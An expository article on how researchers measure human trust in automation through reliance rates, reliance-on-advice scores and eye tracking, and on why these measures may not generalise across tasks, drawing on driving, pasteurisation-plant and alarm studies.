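# Reliance and eye tracking as measures of trust in automation, and how far they generalise across tasks

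## What trust in automation is and how it is measured without asking

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does some of their work, such as an autopilot, a scanner that flags suspect bags, or a program that recommends a diagnosis. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began to measure it seriously in the 1980s and have mostly used questionnaires. They can instead observe what people do, without asking them anything. For example, someone who leaves the autopilot on or stops double-checking the scanner presumably trusts it.

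A driver in a partly automated car must still watch the road while the car steers and brakes. If she has a video playing, an observer might take frequent glances at the road as a sign that she doubts the car, and rare ones as a sign that she trusts it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, put 48 drivers in roughly this position for half an hour in a simulator. A tablet on the steering wheel showed some of them variety shows and the others news, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The 24 drivers who scored higher on a trust scale spent longer looking at the video than the 24 who scored lower. But drivers shown variety shows also looked at the video longer than those shown news, and the choice of programme has nothing to do with trust in the car. For time spent looking at the road ahead, the difference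 between the trust groups was not statistically significant over the whole drive (p = .117), while the difference between the programmes was (p = .008). An observer with only the eye-tracking record would have had trouble telling whether a driver was watching the video because she trusted the car or because she found the programme entertaining.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most of the field uses the definition from Lee and See (2004), who described trust in *Trust in automation* as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, trust plays no role when the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake. This is a problem for laboratory research, where a wrong answer often has no consequences for the participant. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021),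 in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that the experiments did not fully build the elements of trust, including vulnerability, into their procedures. Some of those studies may therefore have measured something other than trust.

Lee and See developed their definition by sorting through older ones, which disagreed about what kind of thing trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, some as a willingness to act, and some as the act itself or the vulnerability that results from it. To organise these definitions, they used a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, a pilot believes that the autopilot has held altitude well so far, feels she can count on it, intends to switch it on after take-off,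 and does so. Her feeling that she can count on it is trust, which is an attitude, while switching it on is reliance, which is a behaviour.

People don't always use automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If trust were defined as using the automation, these operators would count as distrustful. The definition would also mix the effects of trust with those of workload and of self-confidence, meaning a person's belief in their ability to do the task without the system.

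Reliance is acting on an automated system's output or leaving the system in control. Some authors call this dependence. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the corresponding attitude, in which a person's trust matches what the system can do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions.

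### Where each measure sits

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) reviews the measures in use and places each one on a model of trust from research on organisations (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Trust is only one of the model's six parts.

In this model, a person first judges the other party's trustworthiness by its ability, its integrity (whether it keeps to principles the person accepts) and its benevolence (whether its motives fit the person's own). The person's general propensity to trust affects how far that judgement turns into trust, which here means a willingness to take a risk on the other party. If their trust outweighs the risk they perceive in the situation, they take the risk, for example by letting the car steer while they look down at the video. The result then affects their next judgement of trustworthiness.

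Questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, propensity to trust and trust itself, which come early in the cycle. Behavioural measures capture risk-taking, which comes after the person has weighed the danger. Kohn and colleagues accept that behaviour is therefore, strictly speaking, a product of trust rather than a measure of it, although people commonly call it a measure. Because the two methods capture different stages, a questionnaire and a reliance rate can disagree even if neither is faulty.

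Gaze is harder to classify, but it probably belongs with behaviour, as a form of risk-taking. A driver who looks away from the road exposes herself to the car's mistakes about as much as one who takes her hands off the wheel. Kohn and colleagues group eye tracking with physiological measures such as heart rate and brain activity, which they think might give access to the attitude itself. But they also describe it as functionally an expression of checking, which seems more accurate.

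### Kinds of trust

Researchers commonly divide trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's standing tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system. Situational trust is their trust in a system at a given moment, in specific circumstances such as overtaking in rain. Learned trust comes from what they know about the system, first from its reputation or manual and then from using it.

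Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, consider the line between situational and learned trust too blurred, and prefer to separate expectations before use from adjustment during use. They cite an on-road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. The drivers read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their reported trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Gaze recordings from the first and eighth drives would therefore have come from the same people at different levels of trust.

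Trust can also be divided by what it is based on. Lee and See distinguish three bases: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it as they intended). These correspond roughly to Mayer's ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance is the basis most tied to a task, because a system's performance is always at a particular task. A driver who trusts a car because of a hundred uneventful motorway trips has little evidence of how it will handle a car park, though a driver who understands how its sensors work can at least make an informed guess.

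### What questionnaires offer and where they fall short

The most widely used published questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. Its twelve items cover both trust and distrust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) found it in 16 of the studies in its survey of 96 papers. Other scales have as many as 40 items, or divide trust into facets such as perceived reliability and faith. Lee and Moray's short scale asks people how much they trust the system and how confident they are in doing the task themselves, on the theory that people rely on a system when trust exceeds self-confidence. According to Kohn and colleagues, scales that researchers make up for their own studies are more common than any of these, and usually consist of a single question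 such as "how much do you trust this system?"

Reported trust, meaning trust as a person states it on such a scale, has the large advantage that the question is plainly about trust. Its drawbacks are mostly practical. The person has to stop working to fill in a scale, which changes the task and can harm performance, so researchers ask seldom and miss what happens in between. If they wait until the end, they depend on the person's memory. If they ask often, the questions can add to the person's workload. Kohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated use of a six-item workload questionnaire itself raised workload by 18%. Answers can also be biased, and the Jian checklist, for example, tends to produce favourable ones.

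Some researchers have tried to make asking about trust less demanding. In one method, participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, either when cued or whenever they notice a change. This gives many readings with little interruption, but each reading shows only the direction of change since the one before.

More recent studies describe the same limits. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) measured trust with two established scales after people had worked with a robot, and also recorded their behaviour because answers given afterwards may miss changes in trust during the work. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (2019), a study of automated driving, notes that questionnaires are hard to use in applied settings.

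### Measures that do not ask

An implicit measure infers trust from behaviour or bodily signals without asking the person. Kohn and colleagues count 30 measures of trust in total, but the groups they describe add up to 29 (sixteen kinds of self-report, nine of behaviour and four of physiology). The table lists the main implicit measures and how each is usually interpreted.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Usual reading |
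|---|---|---|
| Reliance, in the narrow sense | How often the person takes no action when an alarm system is silent | More reliance, more trust |
| Compliance | How often the person acts as an alarm or recommendation asks | More compliance, more trust |
| Delegation | Whether the person hands over a task they could do themselves | Handing over shows strong trust |
| Intervention | How often the person takes control back | More intervention, less trust |
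| Verification | How often the person checks the system's work | More checking, less trust |
| Response time | How long the person takes to react to an event that the system should handle | Slower reaction, more trust |
| Gaze | How often and how long the person looks at the system or its task | More looking, less trust |

Reliance, in the narrow sense, differs from compliance. A security guard relies on an alarm when he stays seated because it is quiet, and complies with it when he gets up because it rings. Compliance also differs from agreement, since a person may reach the same answer as the system unaided. Some researchers therefore have participants make a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, and count only the cases where the recommendation differs from that judgment.

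The row on response time is easy to misread because researchers also use decision time, which is interpreted the opposite way. A quick decision about whether to take a recommendation suggests trust. But when a person is slow to react to an event that the system should have dealt with, it suggests that they trusted the system and had stopped paying attention. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on response time mixed.

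To measure gaze, the researcher marks out a region of the display or scene, called an area of interest, and counts the looks that fall in it. Monitoring means checking the automated system by looking at it or at the raw information it works on. As expected from the table, the 2019 driving study found that the higher drivers' reported trust, the less they monitored the road.

All these measures can be collected during the task with almost no extra effort, since every alarm, recommendation or glance is a data point. But researchers often average the data, which hides when people's behaviour changed. If someone follows four recommendations and refuses one, the average is a "trust rate" of 0.8, which doesn't show when the refusal happened. People also rely on systems for reasons besides trust, including workload and risk. Kohn and colleagues advise pairing any behavioural measure with a questionnaire.

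Studies of AI advice have adopted the same measures. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) treats users' estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect sign of trust, and cites agreement with wrong outputs as another. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is more cautious and separately records whether people spot errors in a model's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict, and how much trust they report, on the grounds that the three can diverge.

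In this literature, "implicit" can also describe attitudes that people may not know they hold. Psychologists have long used implicit association tests to infer such attitudes from how fast people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (2016) adapted one of these tests to compare attitudes toward robots and humans, and *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) examined how implicit attitudes toward automation affect trust in a particular system. Reliance rates and glance counts are implicit only in the sense that the researcher does not ask people whether they trust the system. They involve no claim about the unconscious, and a driver who ignores the road may know that she trusts the car.

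### Four kinds of generalisation, and trust transfer

A measure of trust generalises when it keeps the same relation to trust after something else changes, such as the people being studied. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots both trusted and relied on automation more than students did. This does not count against reliance as a measure, since trust and reliance were both higher in pilots. Reliance would fail to generalise if pilots and students with equal trust relied on automation to different degrees. Little evidence is available to rule this out, as only eight laboratory studies in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues recruited experts, while 29 explicitly recruited students.

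The conditions can also change while the people and the task stay the same. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, had participants screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Earlier work had linked trust to reliance on a single adviser, but nobody knew whether the link would hold when two advisers disagreed.

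Applying a measure to a new task is harder, because the behaviour it records may have no counterpart there. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish systems that advise, whose outputs a person can accept or reject one at a time, from systems that act alone, which a person has to accept or reject as a whole. A compliance rate makes sense for a baggage scanner but is hard to define for a car that steers itself and recommends nothing.

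There is no sharp line between a new condition and a new task, and Walker and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on when one driving situation ends and another begins. Even on the same stretch of motorway, the meaning of a glance can depend on the driver's duties. Under the standard classification of driving automation, drivers at Level 2 must supervise constantly, so watching a video for a full minute is a lapse. At Level 3 it is ordinary use, because drivers need not watch the road until the car signals them to take over.

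The remaining step is from the laboratory to real use. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies at all among their 96 papers.

How far the relation between trust and glances must generalise across tasks depends on what it is used for. People who trust automation more might glance at it less often in every task, even if the same glance rate indicates wariness in a driver and relaxation in a pilot. A designer comparing two dashboards needs only the direction of the relation to hold, but one setting a warning to sound when glances fall below a certain rate needs that threshold to hold too.

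Trust transfer is a change in a person's trust in a system in one task because of experience in another. It is separate from whether a measure of trust generalises across tasks. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (2023) had the same participants ride in a simulated automated car and a simulated automated sidewalk vehicle, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and recorded when they wanted to take over. Trust would transfer if a smooth morning in the car made someone trust the sidewalk vehicle more, while the measure would generalise if wanting to take over went with low reported trust to the same degree in both vehicles.

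Trust can transfer between tasks even when a measure of it does not generalise. Suppose that riders come to trust the car highly and carry all of that trust over to the sidewalk vehicle, but try to take over more often there because pedestrians pass so close. A researcher who interpreted takeovers the same way in both vehicles would wrongly report that trust had dropped. A measure could also generalise without trust transferring, if takeovers tracked reported trust equally well in both vehicles but experience in one had no effect on trust in the other. A change in behaviour between two tasks is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher has another measure of trust in each.

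## What theory says about inferring trust from behaviour

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes trust as a latent variable, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from something they can observe. Suppose an airport guard pulls aside every bag that a scanner flags. He may do this because he trusts the scanner, but he may also be unsure of his own reading of the X-ray image, too busy to study it, or under orders to pull aside every flagged bag. His behaviour is the same in each case, so a researcher can infer trust from it only if the other causes stay fixed or she has measured them.

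People can trust something without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who follows a doctor's advice without trusting the doctor, because there is no other option. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, complains that researchers often treat trust and dependence (her word for reliance) as perfectly correlated. Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling measures such as reliance rates "trust-related behavioral measures", so that readers don't mistake the behaviour for the attitude.

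### Other reasons to rely on a system

Theorists have worked out the role of self-confidence in most detail. Lee and Moray's theory that people rely on a system when trust exceeds self-confidence can be written as a difference:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

Because only the difference between trust and self-confidence matters, an operator who rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6 should use the automation as often as one who rates them at 4 and 2. A researcher who saw only how often they used it would conclude that they trusted it equally, although the first reports twice as much trust.

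Changing the task can change how much someone relies on an aid, even if her trust in it stays the same. Suppose she sorts pictures into two categories with an aid that she believes is right 80% of the time. (Trust is more than a belief about accuracy, but accuracy is the easiest part to quantify.) She knows that without help she is right 70% of the time on one set of pictures and 90% on another. Assume that her mistakes and the aid's are unrelated. When she and the aid disagree about a picture, exactly one of them is right. On the harder set, the chance that the aid is right is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so she should take its answer. On the easier set, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%, so she should keep her own. If she chooses this way, she follows the aid in every disagreement on the harder set and in none on the easier one, though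 her opinion of it is the same.

Workload also affects reliance. An operator with several other tasks may leave the automation alone because she has no time to check it. With nothing else to do, she might watch it closely while trusting it just as much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, which means monitoring automation too little. They found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Workload is also hard to hold fixed, because the same amount of work can feel harder to some people than to others. In the last of Patton's three experiments, perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation.

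The stakes and the effort of checking are best considered together. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and describe people as weighing the benefit of careful thought against the effort it takes. People are less likely to accept bad advice when it might lead them to send their boss an unprofessional email than when they are only judging the sentiment of a tweet.

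In another invented example, someone supervises a system that she believes works 95% of the time. Each look at it loses her 0.5 points in time but always catches a failure before it does any harm. If a missed failure loses her 20 points, the expected loss from not looking is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, which is more than she loses by looking, so she looks. If a missed failure loses her only 5 points, the expected loss is 0.25 points, so she doesn't look. An observer who took looking as a sign of distrust would report that she doubts the system in the first task and trusts it in the second, even though her belief about it hasn't changed.

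The stakes in laboratory studies are often low. Vereschak and colleagues examined 65 quantitative studies for this and found that only 20 gave participants anything real to gain or lose, such as money or time. Most used virtual consequences such as game points or a simulated crash. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. People who don't believe in the emergency have little reason to check the system's directions, whatever they think of the system.

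Reliance also shows little about trust when people aren't free to refuse. If an airline requires its pilots to use the autopilot in cruise, a reliance rate of 100% shows that they follow the rule. Some laboratory tasks have a milder version of this problem. A participant who sees a scanner's verdict but not the X-ray image can only accept the verdict or guess.

A researcher can hold some of these causes fixed, for instance by giving everyone the same task and payment. Self-confidence varies from person to person, so the researcher has to measure it, either by testing how well people do without the aid or by asking them, which loses the advantage of a measure that needs no questions.

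### Scores for reliance on advice

Many experiments on advice use the judge-advisor framework, in which a person (the judge) receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this framework to research on advice between people. In the most common version for AI advice, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Researchers score the result in several ways, which differ mainly in the cases they count. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for four of the scores below.

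| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the aid ÷ all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Decisions changed to match the aid ÷ decisions where the person at first disagreed with it |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice |
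| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was at first wrong and the aid right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right initial answers kept ÷ cases where the person was at first right and the aid wrong |

Weight of advice applies to numerical answers. Someone who guesses that a crowd contains 200 people, hears 300 from the aid and settles on 250 has moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is undefined if the guess and the advice are the same.

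Agreement with an aid is the easiest score to collect, because it doesn't require recording the person's answer before they see the advice, but it is also the easiest to misread. If a person and an aid are each right 80% of the time on a two-option task, and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of cases even if the person ignores the aid. If each is right 60% of the time, this baseline is 52%, and if each is right 95% of the time, it is 90.5%. Someone who never looked at the advice would therefore appear to trust it much more in an easy task than in a hard one. In practice the baseline may be higher, because people and aids often make mistakes on the same cases, such as blurry pictures.

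Scoring right and wrong advice separately doesn't solve this. In the 80% case, the person who ignores the aid still matches it 80% of the time when it is right and only 20% of the time when it is wrong. Her over-reliance and under-reliance rates make her seem rather good at telling its good advice from its bad. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes the same drawback, but Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took this approach.

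Another 10 used RAIR and RSR, which count only the cases where the person and the aid at first disagreed and one of them was right. The person who ignores the aid gets an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 100%, which accurately describes her behaviour. One score can also change without the other. In one experiment that *Explain To Decide* reviews, adding explanations to the advice affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

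Counting only disagreements has two drawbacks. First, researchers have to collect the person's answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 studies, 20 did this, but Vereschak and colleagues point out that this order is rare outside the laboratory. All seven studies of working prototypes in their survey showed the recommendation immediately. Second, disagreements can be scarce: when the person and the aid are each right 95% of the time, they disagree in fewer than one case in ten.

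Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the restriction into the definition of reliance:

reliance level = probability that the person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own

They then separate two ways of doing badly. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. To tell these apart, they calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information as the person, and the score of a second ideal decision-maker who must also follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, and the difference between the second score and the person's own is the discrimination loss.

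Separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it helps explain a contradiction in earlier work. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. But researchers who analysed such results found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance. These people may have followed the AI on the wrong occasions, whatever their overall rate. The separation matters for measuring trust because spotting an AI's mistakes is a skill. Two people who are equally willing to follow the AI can have very different over-reliance rates if one is better at the task.

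Guo and colleagues' reliance level is probably the closest of these scores to trust, but it still depends on self-confidence. In the picture-sorting example, the reliance level is 100% on the harder set and 0% on the easier one, even though the belief about the aid is the same for both.

### Theories of visual sampling

Gaze also depends on things other than trust. Theories of visual sampling treat each look as a sample of changing information and try to explain how often a person needs to take one. John Senders, who studied how people watch banks of dials, borrowed a theorem from signal processing. Reconstructing a signal whose fastest component has a frequency of W cycles per second requires at least 2W samples per second. A needle that swings at up to 0.1 cycles per second therefore needs a look every five seconds, while one that swings at up to 0.5 needs a look every second. These rates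 don't depend on trust, so someone who looks at the fast needle five times as often as the slow one may trust it just as much.

The speed of the signal isn't the whole explanation either. When experimenters put the fast dials in the middle of the bank, people's looks fitted the theory better than when the fast dials were at the outer edges. The SEEV model, from the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, allows for such effects. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and in its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

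tendency to look at an area = s × salience − e × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

Salience is how strongly the area catches the eye, as a flashing light does. Effort is how much work it takes to move the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often the person expects new information there, which for a dial is roughly Senders's rate of change. Value is how much that information matters to the job. The lower-case letters are the weights given to each factor.

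Trust is not a term in the sum, but it probably affects it through expectancy. A driver who trusts her car expects it to make fewer mistakes, so she has less reason to check. But expectancy also depends on how busy the road is, and the other three factors can change how often she looks even if her expectations stay the same.

This makes it hard to say when someone is looking too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't show that a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails, even if she divides her looks in the best possible way. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of looking for the task and find that she looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called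 complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

An optimal rate has to come from a model of the particular task. Sheridan's *How often supervisor should sample* (1970) gives a procedure for finding how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the highest payoff, assuming that she resets the controls after each look using the best information she has. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out an optimum for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the explanation that reliable automation had made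 them complacent.

Even when the optimal behaviour is known, a departure from it need not reflect trust. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, people decided when to sample a changing signal and predicted its value. In effect, they lost points for sampling often and for predicting badly. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when the optimal strategy called for them. The signal was filtered random noise, so there was no automation to distrust. A researcher who saw the same habit in someone supervising an autopilot could easily mistake it for distrust.

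### Gaze when the task changes

The monitoring example gives a general rule. Let r be the person's estimate of the chance that the system works, L the loss from a failure and c the loss from looking. She should look when (1 − r) × L is greater than c, or equivalently when r is below 1 − c/L. If c is 0.5, this threshold is 97.5% when L is 20 and 90% when L is 5. A look therefore shows only that her estimate is below the threshold for that task.

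People who trust the automation equally should therefore check on it at different rates in different tasks. The view changes faster on a winding road than on a straight motorway, a mistake is more dangerous near pedestrians, and some displays are further from the driver's line of sight. A glance rate that indicates low trust in one task would be a poor cut-off for low trust in another.

The direction of the relation between trust and gaze is more likely to carry over to other tasks. Other things being equal, believing that a system is less reliable can only make looking more worthwhile. But the relation could be strong in one task and undetectable in another. Suppose half the participants think a system is 90% reliable and half think it is 99% reliable. If the penalty for a failure is 20, only the people with the lower estimate should look. If the penalty is 100, the threshold rises to 99.5%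 and everyone should look. If it is 1, the threshold falls to 50% and nobody should. A researcher who ran only the last two versions would find no relation between trust and gaze in either. This might also be why the best strategy in the flight simulation didn't depend on reliability, if the stakes were high enough to justify the same looks in every condition.

Real people don't calculate thresholds, and their looking would presumably change more gradually than this, but the costs would still affect it. Dwell time is further complicated because the eyes can rest on only one place at a time. Drivers look at the road less whenever something else becomes more interesting, as Zhang and colleagues' drivers did when they had variety shows to watch.

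### What behaviour can still show

Behaviour is still worth measuring, and for many purposes it matters more than trust does. A carmaker that wants to know whether drivers will notice a stopped lorry needs to know whether they look at the road more than it needs to know why. Patton makes a similar point about decision aids, where people often make the human-machine team less accurate than the machine alone because they fail to recognise its good recommendations. Designers need to know when this happens, and they can't learn that from an average trust rating of 6 out of 7.

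Behaviour can also be harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. A participant can tick "I trust this system" without consequences, but if she stands to lose money by following bad advice, her choice shows what she is prepared to risk. Many experiments don't take advantage of this. Of the 65 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues counted, 12 used money as an incentive.

The most useful property of behaviour for inferring trust is probably that researchers can record it continuously. Suppose a driver glances at the road twice a minute until the car brakes for no reason, and ten times a minute just afterwards. The road, the dashboard and her driving skill have barely changed, so a loss of trust is a plausible explanation, although surprise could also explain the first few glances.

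Comparing conditions within one fixed task works for a similar reason. Suppose researchers give everyone the same pictures, payment and aid, but tell a randomly chosen half that the aid is 95% accurate and the rest that it is 70% accurate. If the group told 95% switches to the aid's answers more often, this is probably because they trust it more, since random assignment makes the groups similar in self-confidence on average. The inference is weaker if the difference between conditions affects something besides trust. For example, an explanation next to each recommendation might raise trust, but it also takes time to read and might teach people to do the task without the aid.

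Comparisons between tasks are harder. Raees and Papangelis recommend testing whether the existing scores give similar results when similar people do different tasks, and note that studies often fail to relate their scores to the difficulty of the task. Different scores in such a test wouldn't by themselves show whether trust had changed. But if the researchers have also measured the other causes, they can learn more about trust from two tasks together than from either one. If the person sorting pictures chooses sensibly, and the researcher knows how accurate she is without help, then following the aid on the harder set shows that she thinks it is more than 70% accurate, and refusing it on the easier set shows that she thinks it is less than 90% accurate. Similarly, the supervisor who looks when a failure costs 20, but not when it costs 5, must put the system's reliability between 90% and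 97.5%.

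## Laboratory experiments on reliance

Some of the earliest experiments to record both reliance and reported trust used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, which *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump moves it on to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry, which shuts down the plant. She can set the pump's rate herself by typing in a number or switch the pump to automatic, and can change between the two at any time. The measure of reliance is the share of time the pump spends on automatic. After each run, the operator rates how much she trusts the pump.

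### Trust and use in the pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports an experiment that Jieun Lee later copied. Six male engineering students ran plants in which the pump followed its target exactly, missed it by a constant amount or missed it by a varying amount. The display of the pump's rate could have the same kinds of error. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to other components.

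Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use, and found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Patton lists correlations of .71 and −.16 for trust and use, and −.41 for trust and monitoring. Each comes from only six people. If each person counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval around .71 runs from about −.24 to .97, and the one around −.41 runs from about −.92 to .60. The true relation could therefore be strong, absent or the reverse of what they found. Repeated ratings from the same operators can show more about how each person's behaviour changes with trust, but six people are still too few to represent operators in general.

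John Lee, who later co-wrote Lee and See's review, worked with Moray on the same plant. His dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), covers four experiments. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray published related results in 1992. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust dropped when a fault appeared and partly recovered even if the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

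The second experiment, the basis of Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, added ratings of self-confidence. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. In the fourth, as in Muir and Moray's work, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust.

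This can be consistent with the correlations that Patton lists from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, which had 18 participants. All three are slightly negative (−.17, −.18 and −.23), meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to use it a little less. The findings can both hold because a relation can be positive within each person and negative between people. Suppose two operators each use the automation more when they trust it more. One's trust varies between 7 and 9 out of 10, and she uses the automation 10% to 30% of the time because she is good at manual control. The other's trust varies between 3 and 5, and he uses it 60% to 80% of the time because he is bad at manual control. Comparing the two operators, higher trust goes with less use.

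Trust accounts for only part of the 60.9% to 86.5% of use that the 1994 model explains. The model also includes the operators' individual biases, and time-series models of this type usually predict each trial partly from the one before. An operator who always left the pump on automatic would be easy to predict whether or not she trusted it.

Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment with 12 male students at a Japanese university and analysed the nine who kept the plant from shutting down. The correlation between trust and time on automatic was .31 over 324 runs. Each student contributed 36 of these runs, so they are weaker evidence than 324 independent observations would be. In a second replication, with male and female engineering students, the correlation was .09 over 90 runs and was not statistically significant.

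Trust could also change without much change in use. In the first replication, mean trust was 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when its error varied. The pump was on automatic about 65% of the time with the accurate display and 63% with the faulty one. One reason may be that six of the nine operators never switched: three always used manual control and three always used automatic. This measure couldn't detect changes in their trust.

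The second replication included ratings of self-confidence. When operators trusted the pump more than they trusted themselves, they used automatic control 31% of the time, compared with 25% when they were more confident in themselves. This difference is in the direction that Lee and Moray's theory predicts. But in the eight runs where the two ratings were equal, operators used automatic control only 18% of the time, although their mean trust was 95. The theory predicts a rate between the other two. Eight runs are too few to refute it, but they show how badly a low rate of use can misrepresent someone's trust.

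### Responding to alarms and to silence

In the pasteurisation plant, relying on the automation means leaving it switched on. With an alarm, compliance and reliance in the narrow sense are separate responses. Joachim Meyer, who studied how people respond to warnings, argued that the two responses should depend on different kinds of mistake by the alarm.

Suppose a machine runs 1,000 checks, of which 100 involve a real fault. One alarm catches every fault but also gives 100 false alarms, so it is right half the time when it sounds and always right when it is silent. A second alarm gives no false alarms but misses 50 faults, so it is always right when it sounds and right about 95% of the time when it is silent (900 cases out of 950). A sensible operator would hesitate when the first alarm sounded, but wouldn't check the machine while that alarm was silent. With the second, she would act on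 every alarm but might still check the machine occasionally when the alarm was silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether the two responses are independent when people use an imperfect aid to monitor a system. Misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer's argument predicts, but false alarms reduced both. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced reliance, but each also slightly reduced the other response. In experiments with simulated drones, the two responses were closer to independent.

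The most likely explanation is that people learn something specific from each kind of error but also lose some confidence in the aid as a whole. False alarms may reduce this overall confidence more than misses do because they are hard to overlook. A miss can pass unnoticed, especially if the person is busy with something else.

A single "reliance" score can mix two responses, acting when an alarm sounds and not checking when it is silent. Suppose an alarm sounds on 20 of 100 occasions. Anna acts on only 10 of the alarms but never checks when it is silent. Ben acts on all 20 but also checks on 10 of the 80 silent occasions. Each goes along with the alarm on 90 occasions, so both score 90%, although Anna doubts the alarms and Ben doubts that silence means nothing is wrong. In a second task, the alarm sounds on 50 of 100 occasions, and both respond at the same rates. Anna's score falls to 75%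 and Ben's rises to 94%. A researcher might conclude that Anna had lost trust and Ben had gained some, when only the frequency of alarms had changed.

Gaze can be ambiguous in a similar way. Patton notes that in Dixon and colleagues' work, people whose aid often missed faults looked more at the automated task while the aid was silent. Those extra looks are a sign that they doubted silence meant there was no fault. Someone who distrusts an alarm because they think it sounds too often may have no reason to look during the quiet periods, and so may appear to trust it.

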